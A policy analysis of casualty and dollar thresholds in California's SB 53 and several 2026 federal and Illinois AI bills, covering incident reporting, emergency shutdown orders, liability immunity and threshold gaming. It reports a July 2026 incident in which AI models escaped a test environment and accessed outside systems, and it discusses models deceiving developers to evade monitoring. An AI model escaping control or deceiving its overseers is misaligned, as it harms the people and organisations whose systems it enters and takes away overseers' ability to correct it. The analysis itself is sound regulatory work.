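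AI companies could not apply such a limit as confidently as a chemical plant owner could. Engineers have decades of records on how often valves stick and tanks leak, while the chance of an AI-assisted attack depends on what a few people decide to do and on models that are only months old. Two honest estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. A stated probability would still be useful in a disclosure law, because outsiders could challenge it.

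## What the figures trigger: reports, emergency orders and immunity

Whether a low casualty figure protects the public depends on what the law uses it for. SB 53 uses its figures to define which risks a company must assess and disclose, so lower figures would make companies disclose more risks. A bill that Illinois considered in 2026 used similar figures to set when victims could no longer sue, so lowering them would have blocked more claims. Federal proposals use California's figures for still other purposes.

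| Use of the figure | What happens above it | Effect of a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in SB 53 | The company must assess the risk and publish how it manages it | Companies examine more risks |
| Emergency orders, as in the federal FRONTIER Act | The government may suspend the model | The government can act against smaller dangers |
| Immunity, as in Illinois SB 3444 | Victims cannot sue a developer that meets certain conditions | More victims lose their claims |
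| Overriding state law, as in the FRONTIER Act | States may not add their own disclosure or audit duties | States lose power over more risks |

### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Singer and colleagues add that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That depends on the act's definition of a *critical safety incident*, which covers four events:

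- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

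Only a materialised catastrophic risk seems to require more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. One injury is enough if someone has stolen a model's weights or a developer has lost control of the model. Deception requires no injury, but the developer still has to judge whether it makes a disaster above the casualty or dollar threshold more likely.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) leaves deception out of its list of reportable incidents. The omission is significant because deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm.

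California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and either it or the Attorney General may pass them on, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful foundation models.

### The July 2026 incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when two OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and reached the internet, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of tests and got into other organisations' systems.

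Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury in the July escape, so SB 53's clause on loss of control did not require OpenAI to report it, even though most people would call the escape a loss of control. The table compares SB 53 with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from the same month.

| Event | Minimum harm in SB 53 | Minimum harm in the FRONTIER Act | Does the July incident fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
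| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | One death or bodily injury | None | Not on the facts above |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Probably more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Same | No |
| Loss of control | One death or bodily injury | None | Only under the FRONTIER Act |
| Deception of the developer | None, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Only if the models deceived OpenAI |

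Deception is the only event on SB 53's list that might fit. That would depend on whether the models hid what they were doing from OpenAI's staff or monitoring software, since a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI unless the test was designed to provoke deception.

The July incident would have been reportable if California had removed the words "death or bodily injury" from its clause on loss of control, as the FRONTIER Act does. Cutting the state's casualty figure from 50 to five would not have made it reportable. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the act, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

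The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The reports go to the Commerce Department in confidence. From 2028, the department would send Congress and the President a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, so the public might learn little about an incident like the one in July.

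The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", and developers could dispute what it means. At a House hearing on December 2, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation of AI, said that the Hugging Face incident and others like it resulted from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and set the models' objectives (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A developer could argue from the same facts that its model only did what a badly designed test allowed. That argument would be weak if the model had entered another company's systems without permission.

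Without a minimum harm, the clause might also cover trivial events, such as an agent running for ten seconds after a user tells it to stop. Requiring an injury excludes these events, but it also excludes the July escape. A better test might be whether the model reached systems that neither its developer nor its user had authorised it to enter. This would cover many near misses without requiring a casualty count.

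### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act uses California's figures to determine which risks count as catastrophic.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. It would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would have a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided the danger left no time. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. This would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

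An order could stop a company from releasing a model, using it internally or continuing to develop it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to later models that the company trained largely on the suspended model's output. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The casualty figure is easier to meet here than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can therefore qualify before any disaster is close. A model that could foreseeably help someone make a nerve agent arguably presents such a risk from the day of its release, even if nobody has planned an attack. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary suspend any model whose developer had acknowledged a foreseeable and material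 risk of 51 casualties. A court might reject that reading, because the section is about emergencies and the reading would leave the word "imminent" with almost no effect.

The developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales without a judge considering whether the Secretary was right about the danger.

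Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that proposals for emergency powers do not make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a provisional order needs no assessment.

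The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill became law, officials could no longer cite such a risk to withdraw a model through export controls, the method they used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

That limit does not apply to smaller dangers. If officials feared an attack that would injure 20 people, they could still use whatever powers other laws gave them. They might find it easier to restrict a model over 20 possible casualties than over 60, because only the larger danger would require the Commerce Department's procedure.

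### Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers, independent evaluators would examine each developer and its models. If they found a danger above the bill's thresholds, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot, the department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide before the government could block the model.

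Anthropic said the bill set out proposals it had been putting to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A good argument for requiring a judge is that a mistaken or politically motivated order could take a tool away from millions of people.

Anthropic's argument that the figures are California's own is weaker, because California's law puts the burden on a different party. Under SB 53, a company in doubt about a risk can include it in its assessment. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model threatened more than 50 people. It would lose if its evidence showed a danger to only 40, however strong that evidence was.

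Accounts differ on what the government could do next. TechSpot reported that no other department or agency could suspend the model, while Anthropic said that the draft did not restrict the government's other tools. Both could be right if the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, bars other agencies from acting on the basis of catastrophic risk but leaves them free to act for other reasons.

A month before the draft leaked, 20 organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government instead of AI companies, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Under such standards, officials could penalise a developer for weak safeguards without always having to forecast a disaster first, much as a food inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone falls ill. The standards would be hard to write because models change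 every few months.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order action against AI systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Lieu's announcement gives no casualty or dollar figure for that phrase. Depending on the threat, the department could order a model slowed down, restricted to certain users or shut down completely. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

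Milder measures reduce the cliff effect. An official who can only ban a model or leave it alone needs strong evidence of a very large danger, but much weaker evidence could justify limiting access for a week. Suppose the government had learned of the July escape while it was happening. The models had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, which fitted two of California's harm pathways, but nobody could have known whether the damage would reach a billion dollars. That uncertainty might have prevented any order under Anthropic's draft, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act might have let the department start by restricting the models while it investigated.

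### Immunity in Illinois

Illinois SB 3444, sponsored by State Senator Bill Cunningham, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of property damage. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a developer would have qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the safety protocol.

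Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone carry out a chemical attack, and the attack did little damage to property. If it seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue under ordinary law, but if it injured one more, none of them could win without proving that the developer had acted recklessly or on purpose.

The bill's older figure of 100 was better for victims than 50 would have been, because a threshold of 50 would also have given developers immunity after disasters that killed or injured 50 to 99 people. American nuclear law, by contrast, takes defences away from a plant's operator after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

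OpenAI supported SB 3444, telling Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability, because one disaster could bankrupt a company, and fear of that might keep useful models off the market. American nuclear law also limits what operators pay, but in return it makes them contribute to a large compensation fund, whereas SB 3444 required developers only to publish documents.

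Legal scholars criticised that exchange. Gabriel Weil of Touro University told Fortune that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events by meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

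Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That phrase overstates the bill's reach, since developers would still have been liable for smaller disasters and for reckless conduct. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, left out the bill's conditions, and including them might have changed some answers.

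Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, a disclosure law, instead.

The FRONTIER Act contains a similar immunity for the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialised, except for death or serious physical injury that the assessor caused by wilful misconduct. If an assessor carelessly overlooked a flaw, the victims could at least try to sue if 40 people were hurt, but not if 60 were. The immunity might persuade more firms to take on the work, but it would remove one reason to do it carefully.

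### What states could still require

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. In their summary, the sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target.

The casualty figure would affect how much power states kept. Read literally, the bill would still let a state require companies to disclose risks of between 10 and 50 casualties, because it does not class those risks as catastrophic. If Congress lowered the figure to 10, companies would have to examine more risks under federal law, but states could no longer set their own rules for those risks. The figure does not affect incident reports, because the bill overrides state duties to report safety incidents of any size.

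The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for displacing state laws while leaving out the whistleblower protections in the June discussion draft. The bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the Commerce Department, but it would not stop the company from firing that employee afterwards.

### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

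| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk above California's figures | Introduced in July; revised text to follow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | That the system could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk above California's figures | A company's proposal to lawmakers |
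| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | "A serious and immediate danger" | Outline published in November; text to follow |

The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

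The outline of the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, came out the same day. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let states adopt stricter rules. Jacobs said it would also include a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

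Those words could cover an attack on critical infrastructure that threatened to kill three people and cut off a region's electricity for two days, even though that harm would fall well below California's figures. They would also leave more room for argument about which dangers are serious enough to qualify.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill in September. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

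At the December hearing, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies from January. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fall short, and warned that the technology could look entirely different by the time a new regulation took effect. The main federal law against hacking may have a gap. Johnson notes that it requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the AI agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, another Missouri Republican, has suggested making developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Beyer and the other sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking expert advice on its text in November, so they could yet add casualty or dollar figures.

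## Behaviour near the line and the effect of inflation

If legal consequences begin at the 51st casualty, a company may benefit from counting only 50. This is a cliff effect, in which a small change in harm has a large legal effect. Economists have measured how firms and officials behave near such thresholds in other fields. A published threshold could also influence which dangers a company looks for. Inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold easier to reach every year.

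### How a developer could stay below the figures

The simplest way to stay under a threshold is to estimate low. Suppose a model could help someone release a chemical in a building with 500 people inside. If 12 percent of them would die or be seriously injured, the attack would cause 60 casualties and pass California's threshold, but at 9 percent it would cause 45 and fall below it. Nobody has good data for choosing between the two percentages, so a developer that would rather leave the attack out of its framework can pick the lower one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and an estimate of 9 percent might well qualify.

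A developer can also split one event into several, for example by assessing an attack on 40 hospitals as 40 small incidents. SB 53 prevents a similar trick with company size by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, but it has no such rule for incidents.

Once harm has occurred, a developer's third option is to delay reporting it. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If doctors have confirmed 48 serious injuries and are still examining six people, the developer might say that it has not yet discovered a disaster above the threshold. This argument would help it little if it had lost control of the model, since a single injury then requires a report. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make delay easier. Tech Times UK points out that the bill's 72-hour deadline would run from the end of an evaluator's assessment, not from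 the first sign of danger, and that the developer could pay the evaluator.

### Bunching in France and China

The best-known example of firms reacting to a legal threshold comes from France. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council to represent staff, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. It must also create a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) studied the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France there was a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and a shortage of firms at larger sizes.

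From this pattern they estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. For a firm of 50 people, that is a little more than one extra salary a year. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. In a later summary, *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (2017), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen add that some firms split into several legal entities, each below the threshold. They also warn that their estimate leaves out the benefits of the rules, which might be larger than the costs.

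Much of the bunching may come from firms under-reporting their size. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which employers cannot easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Around the threshold, the share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent. Carelessness would not explain why firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

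Understating their size helped firms avoid setting up a works council. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a council jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the *declared* size passed 49. Understating the workforce in a tax return did not affect the firm's taxes and carried no penalty. Trade unions looking for firms without a council usually had only the public figure to rely on.

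These results cast doubt on the estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP, which assumes that firms obey the rules. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They found a weaker jump at 50 but a similar cost, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms. Both studies find that declared sizes cluster just below the line, which matters more for AI laws than the dispute over cost.

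China's experience suggests that death counts can also be manipulated. From 2004 the government gave each province a yearly "death ceiling" for workplace accidents, and officials who exceeded it risked losing promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that the reported totals clustered at the ceiling or just below it. In the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman describes officials in a province with a ceiling of 1,300 making sure to reach 1,300 but not 1,301. The totals for the first three quarters of each year did not cluster this way, so officials apparently adjusted the numbers once they could see how close they were to the ceiling.

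Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. Part of that fall may have been real, since a province near its ceiling also had a reason to make work safer. Fisman thinks officials found some way to adjust the numbers other than hiding bodies, and compares it with reports that Chicago police reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

Under SB 53, a developer would find it fairly hard to manipulate the casualty count after a disaster. It could most obviously exploit the word "serious", which is undefined, but it does not control hospital records the way Chinese officials controlled their own statistics, and dozens of victims would have lawyers.

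The forecast is much less safe from manipulation. Like the number on a French tax return, it comes from the company, and outsiders usually have nothing else to go on. The French researchers could check the declarations against payroll records, but no comparable record exists for an attack that has not happened. SB 53 also does not require developers to publish casualty estimates, which would let others compare them across companies. If developers were shading their estimates to stay under 50, the public would not be able to see a cluster at 49.

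### Small jumps and large ones

How much a developer gains from a low estimate depends on what happens at the line.

| Law or proposal | What changes at the figure | The count a developer would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company has one more risk to assess and disclose | 50 or fewer, though little depends on it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge can block the model | 50 or fewer, and a great deal depends on it |
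| Illinois SB 3444 | A developer that met the conditions escapes most lawsuits | 100 or more |

Under SB 53, crossing the threshold adds little work. A large frontier developer has to write a framework whatever number of casualties it estimates, so a risk of 60 casualties instead of 40 adds some testing and a few pages. The French evidence is still some reason for concern, because a cost of about one salary was enough to make many firms misstate a number when doing so had no consequences. But a developer, unlike a French employer, also has reasons to disclose the risk. A framework that omits an obvious danger looks careless, and safety staff who know about the omission have some legal protection if they report it.

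An immunity creates a much larger jump in the opposite direction. Suppose a careless developer that qualified under SB 3444 would owe each victim of a chemical attack $2 million. With 99 serious injuries and little property damage, it would owe $198 million, and with 100 it would owe nothing. At 99, its lawyers would want to show that one more injury was serious. A victim with a borderline injury would want a court to call it serious when setting compensation and minor when counting casualties. The developer would also have less reason to limit the harm once an attack was under way, although it would presumably still worry about its reputation.

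### Whether the figure narrows what companies assess

Even a company that isn't trying to avoid duties might take the figure of 50 as a guide to what deserves attention. SB 53 gives some grounds for this worry. Under the text in AGORA, every frontier developer releasing a new frontier model must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. None of these requirements obliges a developer to disclose a danger that could seriously injure 30 people.

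The companies' documents suggest that the figure has not led them to narrow their policies much so far. OpenAI and xAI both had mass-casualty figures in their policies before California's governor signed SB 53, and the document OpenAI later wrote to comply with the act covers smaller disasters than its older framework.

Those documents show what companies say they cover, which is weaker evidence than how they spend their testing budgets. The system cards that companies publish with new models are a better source. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already reporting tests for problems such as bias in their system cards before the act existed. If the sections on smaller harms had shrunk since January 2026 while those on weapons and hacking grew, that would support the worry, though rising capabilities could also explain the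 growth.

There is clearer evidence that people shorten the casualty threshold when they repeat it. In its 2026 framework, for example, OpenAI wrote only "fatalities", though it says it follows the statutory definition, which also counts injuries. An analyst who relied on that word alone might exclude a gas attack expected to kill ten people and maim 200.

### "Fifty free kills"

The same numbers caused an outcry in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft became public. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) described the bill as permitting dozens of projected deaths before the government could step in. A headline on the technology site Futurism described a model "poised to kill" more than 50 people, leaving out the injured (Wilkins (2026), *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*). The anger came from both left and right. Novara Media, a left-wing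 British outlet, wrote that a rogue AI "must threaten 50 lives". In the conservative magazine The New American, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) also treated the number of people as the central issue.

Civic Shout's petition *Tell Congress* called the draft a "50-Death AI Safety Gamble". It conceded that the threshold concerned predicted harm, not actual deaths, but asked why regulators should have to predict a catastrophe of that size before acting. It said nobody would let drug companies decide how many people a medicine must harm before regulators could stop it. The petition asked for independent oversight and strong state protections but did not propose a different threshold.

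The phrase "free kills" is wrong for all of these laws, since a company is not entitled to cause 50 deaths just because a risk of that size falls outside a definition. But it is less unfair to Anthropic's draft than it would be to SB 53, because the number in the draft limits a power to prevent harm.

California had used these figures in statute for more than a year before the draft appeared, but complaints of this kind multiplied only afterwards. People evidently object more to the number 50 when it protects a company from an order than when it defines what the company should study. Anthropic's role as author must also have added to the anger, so the episode doesn't show how much of the reaction was due to the wording.

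Ridicule of this kind could discourage companies from publishing specific estimates. An honest estimate of 30 to 200 casualties gives journalists a headline that "significant harm" would not, so a company's communications staff have good reason to cut it. But outsiders need the estimate to judge whether the company has thought about the danger properly.

### What a billion dollars will be worth

None of the three state laws adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, although SB 1047 would have done so every year. If prices rise at a steady rate *i*, the real value of one billion dollars after *n* years is

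$1 billion ÷ (1 + *i*)^*n*.

| | Inflation of 2.5 percent | Inflation of 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | $781 million | $744 million |
| After 20 years | $610 million | $554 million |

The threshold would have to rise to $1.64 billion over 20 years at the lower inflation rate, or $1.81 billion at the higher one, to keep its current purchasing power.

As prices rise, the laws' dollar thresholds cover smaller disasters. The rough power law for cyberattacks (exponent −0.9) implies that about 25 percent more attacks would exceed the threshold after ten years of 2.5 percent annual inflation, and about 70 percent more after 20 years at 3 percent. These percentages assume that attacks otherwise stay the same.

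Inflation lowers the real value of the dollar threshold but does not change the casualty threshold. Fifty deaths are worth $685 million at the Department of Transportation's value of a life. The real value of a billion dollars would fall to that amount after about 15 years at 2.5 percent inflation, or 13 years at 3 percent. Until then, inflation would bring the two thresholds closer together, at least when all the casualties are deaths. After that, the property damage threshold would be easier to meet.

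Someone who thinks a billion dollars is too high might welcome this slow correction. In a disclosure law the effect is mild, because companies would only have to examine somewhat smaller risks. An immunity like the one in SB 3444 would also expand with inflation, so victims of progressively smaller disasters would lose their claims. Inflation would also reduce the real value of the maximum penalty in SB 53. After 20 years at 3 percent, a million-dollar fine would be worth $554,000 in today's money, so California would have a broader law with weaker penalties.

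### The gap in California's review

Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year whether the computing test and the $500 million revenue test for large companies are still appropriate. The department does not have to review the one-billion-dollar threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

Part of this has a sensible explanation. The section is meant to keep the definitions in line with technology, and a computing threshold can become outdated within a few years as training methods improve. That reasoning explains the treatment of the casualty figure, since fifty deaths will be as bad in 2036 as they are now, but not of the dollar figure, whose real value falls whether or not the technology changes. The wording around the figures may also become outdated. "No meaningful human oversight", for example, could cover far more conduct once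 most AI agents work for days on their own.

The department could still mention the dollar figure, since it must assess recent developments relevant to the whole chapter. Legislators can also amend the definition at any time, but they would have to notice the problem without the yearly reminder they get for the other terms.

The annual agency reports in New York and Illinois have no such gap. At the federal level, the discussion draft of June 2026 would have required yearly recommendations on key definitions, starting in 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum compares that duty with California's, so the federal duty may have had the same gap. The draft would also have let the Secretary of Commerce make rules to implement the law, but those rules could not have replaced a dollar amount written into the law itself.

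### Which remedies would help

*Tiers* make each jump smaller. France also has thresholds at 10 and 20 employees, but Garicano and colleagues found that the one at 50, where the most duties begin, is by far the most important. This suggests that several small steps would distort behaviour less than one large one. Trying this in California would not require an amendment, because under SB 53 a company's own capability thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A developer could add levels below and above 50 casualties in its next framework. Tiers would not prevent low estimates if the company could still choose any number within a wide range of uncertainty.

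Ranges deal with that problem better. The developer would publish a range for the number of people a chemical attack would injure, say 15 to 125, instead of a single estimate of 45, and would have to assess the risk if the upper end passed 50. It would also have to state how confident it was in the range. Otherwise a cautious company could set every upper end at a million, and a careless one could set it at 49 and avoid the assessment. At 90 percent confidence, about one event in ten should fall outside the published range. Outsiders could check this over time, though mostly against tests and smaller incidents because there are so few disasters. Companies may resist publishing ranges, given what the newspapers did with a single number.

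Indexing the dollar threshold to inflation is the easiest way to preserve its real value, but the states would have to agree on the index. If California's prices rose by 3 percent a year and national prices by 2.5 percent, a $1 billion threshold would reach $1.34 billion after ten years under a California index and $1.28 billion under a national one, so states that now share one figure could end up with two. Using a national index in all three laws would avoid this, and rounding to the nearest $50 million would keep the number easy to remember.

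*Scheduled review* can correct problems that an index cannot, such as the lack of a definition of "serious injury". California could provide for it by adding "catastrophic risk" to the list in section 22757.14. But reopening the definition every year would give companies and their critics a regular chance to argue over the number, and each change would need the legislature's approval. A review every five years, with automatic indexation in between, would lead to fewer disputes. It would also suit the casualty figure, which has no reason to change often.

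Near-miss reporting does not depend on a casualty count, so a company could not avoid a report by counting 50 injuries instead of 51. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the June federal draft required reports of critical safety incidents even if nobody had been harmed, though it left out models that deceive their developers. A company could still argue that an event was too minor to be a near miss, or avoid looking closely at its logs. In the interview with AEA, Fisman advises people who design such rules to put themselves in the place of those who must follow them.

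Safety teams will report incidents more readily if doing so does not lead to a fine or bad press. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summary must leave out company names. This secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a company that never reports anything. California's Office of Emergency Services will see the individual reports, so it could compare developers of similar size and ask those that report no near misses why.
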